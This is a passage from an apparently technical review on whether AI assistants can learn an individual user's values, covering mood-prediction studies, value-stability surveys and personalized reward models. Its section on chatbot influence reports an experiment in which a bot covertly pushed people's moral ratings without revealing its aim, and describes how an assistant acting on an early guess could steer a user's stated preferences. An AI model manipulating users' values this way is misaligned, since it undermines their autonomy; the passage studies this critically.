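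Pooled and person-specific models performed almost equally well at predicting adolescents' emotions from their writing. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) predicted the negative emotions of 97 adolescents from what they wrote in short daily surveys. The median participant completed 77 surveys in one version of the study and 66 in the other. The pooled model explained 11% to 38% of the variance across everybody's answers, but only 6% to 11% within the average individual. The person-specific models explained 6% to 10% within individuals, but their typical error was smaller (0.47 to 0.76 points, against 0.52 to 0.88 for the pooled model).

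The signs of distress varied from person to person, so that one adolescent felt worse when writing about family and another when writing about work. The pooled model could miss these personal signs and still predict about as well as the person-specific models, because it had enough data to learn many weak signs that most people share. When the team picked the best model for each participant, predictions correlated significantly with reported emotions for 91% to 95% of participants. Those percentages are probably too high, because when many models are compared, one can come out best partly by luck. For anger, the best model was a pooled one for 44% of participants.

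### Rare events

The total length of a record can be misleading if the events of interest are rare. In *Predicting obsessive-compulsive disorder episodes in adolescents using a wearable biosensor* (2023), Lønfeldt, Olesen and colleagues gave adolescents a wristband that measured pulse, sweating and skin temperature. The adolescents pressed a button whenever their obsessions or compulsions bothered them. Eight of the adolescents wore the wristband in daily life, for a combined 2,405 hours. The team trained a separate model for each adolescent on the earlier part of their record, and a pooled model on the earlier parts of all eight records.

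The table scores both on later data, using a measure called F1 that counts missed episodes and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Episodes in training data | Episodes in test data | Own model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 37 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 223 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 296 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
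| 867 | 69 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Personal models with fewer than 50 episodes mostly failed, and so did the one with 72. But these results can't establish a threshold of 50, because the five adolescents with the fewest episodes had only five test episodes in total. One of them had none, so no model could have scored above zero for that adolescent. The three longer records are better evidence. The pooled model did clearly better than the personal model on one of them and about as well on the other two.

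For the adolescent with 223 training episodes, more personal data didn't help. The team suspected that something had changed between the training and test periods, such as an illness or new surroundings. The pooled model's training data also included this adolescent's own earlier data, so its success doesn't show that other adolescents' data alone would have been enough. Performance fell when the team tested models on adolescents who weren't in the training data.

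### What carries over to values

Which model did better depended on more than the number of observations. About 245 answers were enough to learn how thoughts depended on one factor, current activity, but 116 days were too few to learn how mood depended on 21 phone measures. Pooling people's data helped when they shared many weak patterns or when one person supplied few events. Separate models did better when the same behaviour meant different things in different people and each person's record was long enough to show it.

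The psychology result most applicable to AI is probably that knowing a person's own average is useful. An assistant can learn that a user generally cares more about achievement than most people do long before it can learn what makes achievement matter more to her on a given day. Developers should therefore compare a person-specific model with both the population model and a population model adjusted for the user's usual priorities. If they compare it only with the unadjusted model, they may conclude that the assistant understands what changes her priorities from day to day when it has only learned her average.

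They can also use a simpler model. Tracking only her position on the two main axes of Schwartz's circle requires four lagged effects instead of 100. If those effects still explain 10% of the variation, the break-even point in the rough formula falls from 102 occasions to 22. This works only if the circle describes her values reasonably well.

The assistant would collect its evidence much more slowly than these studies did. A researcher can ask about mood five times a day, but the assistant in the job-offer case saw only three conflicts between career and family in several months. At a rate of three every four months, observing 102 conflicts would take more than 11 years, and they wouldn't occur at the equal intervals a VAR model assumes. Asking the user seven times a day could produce enough answers in about a month. But most of those answers would be about meetings and meals, and the assistant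 might learn little from them about how she would weigh a move abroad.

Mood researchers could also check their predictions against participants' continuing reports of how they felt. An assistant that drafts an eager acceptance of a job offer may never find out whether the user sent it because she wanted the job or because she didn't read the draft closely. Unless she answers at least some such questions herself, a developer can't measure held-out accuracy on her values, however long the assistant's record of her is.

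## How people's values change, and how chatbots change them

Even an assistant with plenty of evidence about a user has to decide how long to rely on it. Three episodes from last spring may no longer reflect her values if she has since had a child or changed her mind. The assistant may also have influenced some of what she says today, because talking to a chatbot can change how people answer questions about their values.

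### How quickly evidence about values goes out of date

Researchers can ask the same people about a value twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This retest correlation is high if people keep their positions relative to one another. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) surveyed four groups twice, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel) followed 465 students for three years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) has the longest record, with seven surveys of the same 1,599 Dutch adults.

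| Study | People | Gap | Retest correlations across values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 adolescents | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 465 adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch adults | 1 year | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.38 to 0.48 |

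A correlation below 1 can mean that people changed or that the questionnaire is noisy. In the Dutch data, the average correlation was 0.54 after one year, 0.53 after three and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the shortfall is probably noise or passing fluctuation, because it is already large after one year and then grows slowly. If noise lowers every correlation by the same proportion and real change lowers it by a fixed percentage each year, one questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.55, and people's true levels correlate at about 0.80 over 12 years.

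We can convert this to the errors used earlier for shrinkage. If using the population mean gives an error of 1, a fresh questionnaire lowers it to 0.45 and one from twelve years ago lowers it to 0.65. Even a perfect record from twelve years ago would leave an error of 0.36. Old evidence about a value trait is therefore much better than none, but these figures may overstate its value because Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel. Values were also less stable in the youngest generation, aged 16 to 28 at the start, with an average twelve-year correlation of 0.34.

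Each person's ranking of the values was also fairly stable. The average correlation between a person's rankings in 2008 and 2020 was 0.61, though a quarter of people were below 0.47 and a quarter were above 0.84. Some of this stability comes from priorities that nearly everyone shares. In the adolescent study, the average correlation between a student's earlier and later profiles was 0.66, but it was only 0.45 for the part of the profile that differed from the average student's. A population model could have supplied the shared part without any data on the student.

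### Average change and individual change

An assistant could update an old estimate by adding the typical change for someone of the user's age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years and found that average values kept changing up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation changed most. For example, they came to care more about benevolence and security and less about stimulation and power.

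Individuals differ too much for this correction to be reliable. In the Dutch growth model, the importance of stimulation fell by about 0.55 points on average over 12 years in the youngest generation, but the standard deviation of individual changes was about 0.46. If the changes are normally distributed, stimulation became more important to about one in eight people in that generation.

The importance people placed on achievement didn't change on average in any generation, but it rose for some people and fell for others. Leijen and colleagues conclude that it did not change within individuals, but their own model estimates a standard deviation of about 0.27 points for individual changes over 12 years, compared with 0.41 for the differences between people at the start.

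Even with several surveys of the same people, it is hard to tell who changed. Support for legalising marijuana among US adults rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% within ten years. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) showed by simulation that small changes in many people and large changes in a few could explain one panel's answers equally well. They then simulated people whose true changes they knew and tried to pick out the changers from their answers. They correctly classified 36% and 43% of them in two simulations with three interviews per person, and 61% in one with 17 interviews per person.

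Major life events may predict changes in a person's values better than the passing of time does. Bardi and colleagues gave the Australian adults a score for events such as bereavement, and it correlated at 0.25 with how much their values changed overall, while age correlated at −0.15. Tradition was the only value whose amount of change the score predicted, and it didn't predict whether tradition would become more or less important. So if the user has a baby, the assistant has a reason to become less certain about her priorities in general, but the score alone gives it no reason to assume that family now comes first.

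### Whether one value pulls others with it

If an assistant learns that achievement has become more important to a person, Schwartz's circle of values suggests that benevolence, on the opposite side, has become less important to them. Bardi and colleagues tested this by subtracting each person's first score on a value from their second and checking which changes went together.

In all four studies, neighbouring values tended to change in the same direction and opposing values in opposite directions, so the changes formed roughly the same circle as the values themselves. There were exceptions. Hedonism and stimulation are neighbours, but among students surveyed three months apart, those who came to care more about hedonism tended to come to care less about stimulation. Vecchione and colleagues also found a circular pattern of change, using four surveys and the longer list of 19 values.

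The tendency is modest. Two dimensions accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in changes, and they would account for at least 22% even if ten centred values were otherwise unrelated. Bardi's studies also measured only one change per value for each person, so the pattern still comes from comparing people with one another. It could reflect a passing mood on one of the two days, as Bardi and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that sees achievement become more important to her has reason to ask about family, but not enough evidence to change that part of her profile.

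### Asking the same moral question again

All these studies used questions about values in general. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same concrete moral choices more than once. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependants. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 people in the analysis, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled.

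On three easy pairs, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, with individuals ranging from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

People still agreed with themselves much more than with others. On one hard pair, 53% of answers favoured the first patient, so answers from two different people would disagree about half the time. Judging by the average and spread of people's consistency, two answers from the same person disagreed only about 20% of the time. Most of the disagreement between people therefore reflected lasting differences between them.

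Boerstler and colleagues found a smaller gap when they compared predictive models. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of possible choices, compared with 73% for models of different people. But the same-person models each learned from one session, while the different-person models learned from all of a person's sessions, so noise lowered the 80% more. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also collected people's preferences over two weeks, and individual models still predicted better than group models in both of its datasets.

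### What a changed answer means

A person who gives a different answer the second time may have slipped, may be undecided, or may have changed her mind.

On the hard pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds otherwise, so haste doesn't seem to explain these flips. People also flipped more when their own priorities gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This fits either noise or indecision in close calls.

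Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that people changed how they decided, because real people's session models agreed 80% of the time, compared with 89% for simulated people who applied one rule without error. But agreement would also fall below 89% for someone with fixed priorities who wavers on close calls, so this doesn't establish a change of view.

Each explanation requires different evidence:

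| Explanation | Likely pattern of answers | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed preference | One answer dominates, with scattered exceptions | Repeat the question and follow the majority |
| Indecision | Close to an even split | Stop counting and ask what would settle it |
| Changed view | One answer up to some date, then the other | Use only the answers since the change |

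If a user gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. If she is undecided, she has no usual answer for repeated questions to reveal. It may not matter which option the assistant then picks, unless the choice affects others. Boerstler and colleagues point out that patients care who gets a kidney even if the person deciding does not. Similarly, a partner who would have to move abroad would care about that choice even if the user did not.

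The assistant can detect a changed view only if it records the order of the answers. Eight answers for one option and two for the other can come in 45 orders, and only two of these contain a single switch. So if the last two answers both differ from the first eight, that is weak evidence of a change. The consistency score in the kidney study ignores order, so it would be the same if the two answers were scattered slips.

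An assistant that detects changes in a person's preference faster is less accurate while that preference is stable. If it follows the majority of the person's last nine answers, it is right 99.6% of the time when the preference is stable, but needs five new answers to notice a switch. If it follows the majority of the last three, it needs only two new answers, but its accuracy while nothing changes falls to 95%.

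### How far a chatbot can move the answers

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. One dilemma, close to the user's own, was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner is happy to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and rated the importance of values on a six-point scale.

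For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots' instructions did not mention any values and prohibited recommendations. Even so, all three chatbot groups moved from social values towards personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect). Most of the effect came from self-enhancement, the side of the circle that includes achievement.

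The difference from the readers had disappeared by the third dilemma, which came a few minutes later and didn't involve AI. Nearly a third of the narrowing came from the readers, whose scores drifted in the same direction. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time to think may explain some of the original shift.

A deliberately persuasive chatbot might have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. After rating each act, they chatted with a bot for five minutes. In four of the chats, the bot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 without revealing this aim. In the other four, it made small talk about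 subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again.

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Bot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two bots equally likeable and convincing. The immediate shift looks real, because ratings barely moved over the same five minutes when the conversation was small talk, even for acts that people had first rated high or low.

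The two-week result is much less secure. The bot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance (regression to the mean). If ratings average about 6 and have a two-week retest correlation of 0.5, ratings of 7.48 and 3.19 would move to about 6.7 and 4.6 without any persuasion, which is close to the figures in the table.

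Teng and colleagues argue that they ruled this out by comparing the persuaded ratings with small-talk ratings that had also started above 5. Only the small-talk ratings fell between the end of the chat and the follow-up, but that fall brought them closer to the persuaded ones. The paper doesn't report the test that matters, which is whether the two sets of ratings still differed after two weeks, allowing for where they started. Also, the study measured judgments of particular acts, which can change without any change in a person's value traits.

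### How an early guess confirms itself

Neither experiment used a bot that acted on a guess about the user's values. With an assistant that does, a shift in what she says can feed back into the evidence. In the job-offer case, this could happen as follows:

1. The assistant sees three career-first episodes and guesses that she puts career first.
2. When she asks about the offer, it therefore dwells on seniority and salary and mentions her family briefly.
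3. She replies that it would be a big step for her career, partly because that is what they have been discussing.
4. The assistant records this as a fourth piece of evidence and leans further towards career in its next reply.

The first three items shaped the conversation that produced the fourth, so the fourth is not independent of them. Even her wording may come from the assistant. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' advice shared more words and meaning with their own chatbot's messages than with another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

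A statement is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely from one kind of person than from another. In the earlier example, career-first users favoured career 80% of the time and others 40%, so each career statement doubled the odds that she was career-first, and each family statement divided them by three (0.2/0.6). If the assistant's emphasis leads both kinds of user to favour career 80% of the time, a career statement is no evidence of which kind she is.

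Suppose that she is not career-first, but the three episodes have brought the assistant to 75% confidence that she is. It then counts 20 statements at face value, as though it had no influence on them:

| Share of her statements that favour career | Assistant's confidence that she is career-first |
|---|---|
| 40% (no influence) | 0.1% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 98.5% |

If the assistant doesn't influence her, her statements soon correct its mistake. Above about 61%, the assistant becomes more certain of a false conclusion the longer they talk. If statements like hers shift as much as questionnaire scores do, a shift as large as the one Rahman and colleagues measured would raise her 40% to between 55% and 60%, just below that threshold. An assistant that acted on its guess might move her further. The chatbots in that study moved people towards self-enhancement without any guess about them, so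 a discussion of a job offer could start the loop by itself.

The user might also permanently value her career more, partly because of these conversations. The assistant's model would then be accurate, but the assistant would have helped create the preference that the model predicts. More data can show that this happened, but whether the assistant should act on a preference it helped create is an ethical question.

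### Separating learning from influence

Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring a person's values before the conversation, independently of it, or again after a delay. Before discussing the offer, the assistant could ask the user what matters most to her about it and store that answer separately from later ones. It could also give less weight to statements that repeat its own points than to things she did without its involvement.

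To measure the assistant's influence, developers can randomly choose, for each conversation, whether it acts on its guess about the user or follows the population model. Apart from chance, any difference in what users say afterwards is then due to the assistant. Randomising whether the bot argued for strictness or leniency would also fix the persuasion experiment. Regression to the mean would then affect both groups equally, and any gap between them after two weeks would be the lasting effect.

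Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in career statements takes about 97 conversations of each kind, and a single user won't have that many about job offers. Developers would have to pool data from many users, which would show the assistant's average influence but not its influence on a particular user. The practical test for one user is to ask her again after a few days in which she and the assistant haven't discussed the offer. If she wanted the job on Monday evening after a long chat about it but is unsure on Friday, the assistant shouldn't count Monday's answer as evidence that her career comes first.

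## Experiments with reward models fitted to individual users

Developers can test a person-specific model directly by fitting a reward model to some of a person's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and checking whether it predicts the rest. They can then run the same test on a reward model fitted to everyone. Researchers have done this with real and simulated users, and their results conflict. One personalized reward model beat a shared one after three choices per person, while another still hadn't beaten a shared one after 50.

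### How developers fit a reward model to one person

Many of these methods start from an existing reward model, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, e(x,y). In the model that Eldagla and colleagues used, the list has 4,096 entries. A direction is a set of weights on those entries. Multiplying the list by a direction gives a score for one way in which responses differ, such as how cautious they are. The personalized score for user u is

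r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) · V(w + d_u)

V contains K directions shared by all users. As before, w contains the shared weights, here one per direction, and d_u contains the amounts by which user u's weights differ from w.

Suppose one direction measures caution, and a cautious reply to a job offer scores one point higher on it than a bold reply. If the replies are otherwise equal and the shared weight on caution is 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the cautious reply a 73% chance of being chosen. If a user's departure from the shared weight is −2, her own weight is −1. The bold reply's reward is then one point higher, and the model predicts a 27% chance that she will choose the cautious reply.

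Developers fit V, w and the departures together, using choices from many users. For a new user, they keep V and w fixed and fit only d_u. With eight directions, that means learning eight numbers about her instead of 4,096. Five choices still can't determine eight numbers, so they usually penalise large departures. Like shrinkage, the penalty keeps d_u near zero unless her choices are strong evidence for moving it.

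An earlier method of this kind is LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. "Low-rank" means that it uses few directions. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so with a single direction it has to assign every user the same preferences. Eldagla's team allows negative weights in its method, reward basis decomposition. On simulated users with opposing tastes, reward basis decomposition predicted 89% of choices with one direction. LoRe predicted 51% with one direction and needed two to reach 89%.

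### Gains from a few preference pairs

A language model can also personalize its scores by reading a user's past choices as text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a model to describe what a user seems to want from the current kind of request, turn the description into weighted criteria, and score responses by them. They tested it on choices by 131 real users of Chatbot Arena:

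| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| P-GenRM, 1 pair per user | 59.8% |
| P-GenRM, 2 pairs | 64.6% |
| P-GenRM, 3 pairs | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, 4 pairs | 72.5% |
| Shared reward model | 67.2% |

One or two pairs made predictions worse than the shared model's, an example of premature personalization. Three pairs made them 5.5 points better, and a fourth brought no further improvement. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so three may not be a meaningful threshold. A shared model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion reached 71.1%, close to the smaller personalized model's score.

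The benchmark included only Chatbot Arena users whose choices looked highly personalizable, so the 72.7% comes from people for whom a person-specific model had an unusually good chance of working. The three pairs and the choices to be predicted were also all about chatbot answers, whereas the assistant in the job-offer case has three observations that differ in kind from the decision it has to predict.

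Some of the gain appears to come from the user's own preferences. When the team scored responses using the preferences of eight similar users and none of the user's own, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9%. On 720 real users from another dataset, PRISM, it fell from 65.3% to 57.7%, below the shared model's 63.3%.

Users' statements about themselves can help a model as much as its inferences from their choices. On a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 model correctly predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographic facts, 64.0% after inferring a persona, and 64.2% after reading the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave. The differences are small, but writing one instruction takes a user less effort than comparing many pairs of answers.

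Two other teams tested their methods on simulated and real users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a range of possible preferences, which narrows as the user supplies more pairs. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds training data by estimating how each user would judge responses that nobody has rated. The table gives accuracy for users the models hadn't seen in training. The last column gives the fraction of the shared model's errors that the personalized model removed.

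| Study | Users | Shared model | Personalized model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, very different from one another | 90.5% | 95.1% | 48% |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, fairly similar | 94.6% | 96.4% | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated, fairly similar | 89.0% | 95.5% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated, judging responses that people had rated | 63.2% | 71.2% | 22% |
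| Lee and colleagues | Real, summaries of Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.4% | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Real, summaries of Reddit posts | 65.2% | 70.3% | 15% |
| Lee and colleagues | Real, PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | 4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Real, Chatbot Arena | 78.1% | 81.0% | 13% |

Personalization removed between a fifth and three-fifths of the errors for simulated users, but at most about a seventh for real users. The Chatbot Arena result is the most encouraging for an assistant with little evidence, because each new user there supplied only 12 pairs.

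The gains also depend on how good the shared model is. On "fairly similar" simulated users from the same benchmark at the same setting, Lee's shared model scored 94.6% and Xu's scored 89.0%. Most of the gain in Xu's study would disappear if it were measured against Lee's shared model. On the simulated users who judged human-rated responses, Xu's shared model did worse than the reward model it started from, which scored 67.4% without further training.

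Personalized models can also do worse than a shared one on simulated users. In Lee's most diverse setting, four earlier personalized methods all scored below the shared model on average. One of them, PReF, predicted 94.4% of choices for the users it was trained on but only 81.1% for new users, nine percentage points below the shared model.

Asking well-chosen questions takes the least data. In the dinner experiment by Pădurean and colleagues, five questions were enough for most real participants to prefer the system's pick to the default answer. But the team didn't compare the system's pick with the dinner that other participants liked best. If most people liked the same few dinners, a population model might have picked almost as well without asking anything.

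### What remains without the individual terms

None of these comparisons fully separates what a model learned about one person from what it learned about everybody. Eldagla's team built reward basis decomposition to separate the two, and applied it to two datasets of real people's choices. In PRISM, about 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers in conversations with an emphasis on values and controversial topics. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. The team used 200 of its English-speaking users, who had a median of 225 preference pairs.

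On Community Alignment, the starting reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and the personalized model predicted 67%. When the team set every user's departure from the shared weights to zero, accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points, or about six of the 9,010 held-out choices. That is well within the variation between runs, so the whole improvement came from the shared weights rather than from fitting individual users.

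The penalty on large departures might have suppressed real differences between users, so the team tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The individual terms didn't help at any strength. The terms also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

For new users, the team fitted the shared part to 140 people and then adapted it to each of the other 60:

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | Adapted to the user | Difference |
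|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6664 | 0.6540 | −0.0124 |
| 10 | 0.6664 | 0.6550 | −0.0114 |
| 25 | 0.6664 | 0.6630 | −0.0034 |
| 50 | 0.6664 | 0.6611 | −0.0053 |

The loss after five pairs is no larger than its variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that early adaptation does harm. The adapted model did worse at all four sizes, which is better evidence that adaptation brings no large benefit.

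The shared weights transferred well between people. When the team split a larger sample of 941 users into two halves and fitted weights to each, the weights from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did (0.670 against 0.672). The weights transferred badly between datasets. On Community Alignment, weights fitted to PRISM scored 0.60. In the same test, the original reward model scored 0.64 and weights fitted to Community Alignment scored 0.71. Differences in the people, prompts or responses could each explain that gap. Choosing the right data for the population model mattered much more here than knowing who the user was.

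### Would the method have found individual preferences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect differences between users, because a null result would mean little if it couldn't. They created 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some qualities of a response and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pairs of responses. At least two users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. In one run, a single shared direction correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction correctly predicted 91%.

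The team also planted preferences in the real PRISM data. They split the users into two groups and altered the numerical representations of the responses so that one group favoured a chosen quality and the other disliked it. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 0.54 without the planted preference and 0.83 with it. The method can therefore recover individual preferences from as little data as PRISM provides, if the preferences are strong and simple enough.

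The planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If such differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 entries, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the total, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as that. The model also had to learn only which of two groups each user belonged to. Real people may differ in many smaller ways, and this control doesn't show that the method would detect them.

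Eldagla and colleagues write that their null results concern what the method can recover with this representation, type of model and amount of data, and that real preferences may be weaker or take another form. They used two datasets and one underlying reward model. The method matched only about half of the simulated users to their own direction rather than someone else's, even though these users' preferences were clear by design.

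### When a user's own model does worse

Training a separate reward model on each person's history is riskier than reward basis decomposition, which pulls users towards shared weights. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained such models for real people who had written many headlines, abstracts or product reviews. A language model produced up to 30 drafts in the user's style, and a reward model picked one. The team then measured how many words and phrases the chosen draft shared with what the user had actually written.

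The table shows the correlation between each reward model's scores and that measure. The team adjusted these correlations for users and requests on which a model failed.

| Task | One global model | Separate model per user | Separate model that also estimates its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
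| Posts on a topic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

On product reviews, the ordinary user-specific model did worse than the global one, although its average correlation was slightly higher before the adjustment. For five of the 20 users (25%), the user-specific model gave nearly the same score to every draft and so couldn't choose between them, a failure that was not visible in the average. The global model did not have this problem with any user.

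These failures were more common among users whose drafts all matched their real writing about equally well. A model trained on such a user's data can keep its errors small by always predicting the average. To fix this, Zhang and He had the model estimate how uncertain each prediction is and learn less from examples it can't predict. This prevented the failures on all five tasks, and the user-specific model then beat the global one on each.

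A personal model can therefore lose to the global model even when the person's data are useful, as happened here because the training method made poor use of them. But the study chose the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories for each task, and the amount of data mattered. On headlines, the improved model did barely better than a random pick among 30 drafts when it trained on a tenth of each user's data. The study also measured wording, which reveals a person's style much more directly than their values.

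### Why the results conflict

Simulated users may differ from one another more than real people do. Lee's experiments give this some support. The benchmark lets researchers set how much the simulated users differ, and moving from the most diverse setting to the most uniform cut the gain for new users from 4.6 points to 1.8, close to the 1.4-point gain for real users in PRISM.

Simulated users can be too diverse if their tastes come from randomly drawn weights, or too similar if a language model plays them. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries and compared them with users played by language models. The simulated users were far more alike than the real ones, and they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Results from tests that use only simulated users therefore partly reflect how those users were built.

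Simulated users are also more consistent than real people. In the benchmark that both Lee and Xu used, each user applies one fixed set of weights to every choice. Pădurean's study used real people, but half of them played a character from a short description instead of following their own tastes. After 20 questions about images, 90% of those playing a character preferred the system's pick to the default, compared with 82% of those choosing for themselves. After ten questions about dinner, the figures were 89% and 86%. These results are consistent with clear preferences being easier to learn, although gaps of this size could be due to chance.

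We can work out how much inconsistency would hide. Suppose a user's usual preference matches the shared model's on a fraction s of pairs, and she gives her usual answer a fraction q of the time. A perfect model of her would then beat the shared one by

(1 − s) × (2q − 1)

If a user differs from the shared model on 10% of pairs and always answers consistently, a perfect model of her preferences would predict her choices 10 percentage points more accurately than the shared model does. If she gives her usual answer only 75% of the time, the gain is five points. Noise in her answers therefore reduces the gain, and it also makes her preferences harder to learn, since a weak preference takes hundreds of choices to detect. But noise alone can't eliminate the gain unless her answers are random.

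Annotators may agree about most chatbot answers, but these results don't show that they do. Swapping the weights of the two halves of Community Alignment users barely worsened predictions, but two halves of a divided population would also have the same average. An accuracy of 0.67 doesn't show agreement either, because the errors could come from disagreement between people or from inconsistency within them. Only repeated answers to the same pair can separate the two.

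Agreement may also depend on what the prompts are about. Most people want a fluent and correct answer to a factual question, whatever they value. Eldagla's team compared the shared direction on Community Alignment with 11 named qualities and found it clearly related to confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not to safety or values. These labels are rough, because the directions for some qualities changed a lot when a different language model wrote the example texts.

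Personal terms didn't help on PRISM, even though many of its conversations are about values. This suggests that prompts aren't the whole explanation, but PRISM has only about a tenth as much data per user, and its ratings don't isolate values either. One participant gave values a weight of 61, compared with 98 for factuality and fluency and 100 for helpfulness. Someone can disagree with an answer about abortion and still rate it above a badly written one that they agree with. Neither dataset is therefore a strong test of individual values. A strong test would need many choices per person between equally good answers that take different sides.

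Overfitting explains LoRe's poor result on Community Alignment, where it predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones. Its eight shared directions have 4,096 entries each, which gives it 32,768 numbers to adjust, plus another 1,600 in the users' weights. The team had about 27,000 training pairs, so LoRe could nearly memorise them. With one direction, it almost matched the original reward model, but it fell further behind as the team added more.

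Reward basis decomposition overfitted much less (0.725 in training and 0.67 on new choices), but its individual terms still added nothing, so overfitting can't explain that null result. Overfitting doesn't explain Zhang and He's failures well either. When they cut the number of adjustable parameters in the user-specific models to a quarter, the models failed for just as many users.

A formatting error explains some of the earlier optimism about LoRe. LoRe's released code stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by the brackets. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. Testing on held-out data hadn't caught the error because that data had the same formatting.

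Much of the remaining conflict between P-GenRM and reward basis decomposition may be due to differences in user selection and method. Zhang, Lin and their team tested users a filter had selected as personalizable, and their model takes choices as text and adapts its criteria to each request. Eldagla's team applied no such filter and looked for a fixed set of weights for all of a user's requests. Someone who wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about philosophy could benefit from the first approach but not the second. Running both methods on the same unfiltered users would show how much each difference matters.

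### Own model, another user's model, shared model

To make such results easier to interpret, Eldagla and colleagues propose that developers compare how well three models predict each user's held-out choices: one fitted to that user, one fitted to another user chosen at random, and one fitted to everyone.

A personalized model can beat a shared one for reasons unrelated to the person, such as having more parameters or more careful training, which is why the comparison with another user's model matters. Another user's model has the same form and a similar amount of data, so if a user's own model predicts her choices better, the likely reason is that it was trained on her data. In the run with 60 simulated users, their own models scored 0.91, other users' models 0.58 and the shared model 0.52. On PRISM and Community Alignment, people's own models did no better than other people's.

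Beating another user's model isn't enough to justify using her own, however, because the shared model may be better than both:

| Result on held-out choices | Likely reason | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Own model beats both others | The data reveal useful individual preferences | Personalize for choices of this kind |
| Own beats another user's, but not the shared model | Individual preferences exist, but the data are too few or too noisy | Keep the shared model and collect more data, or shrink more |
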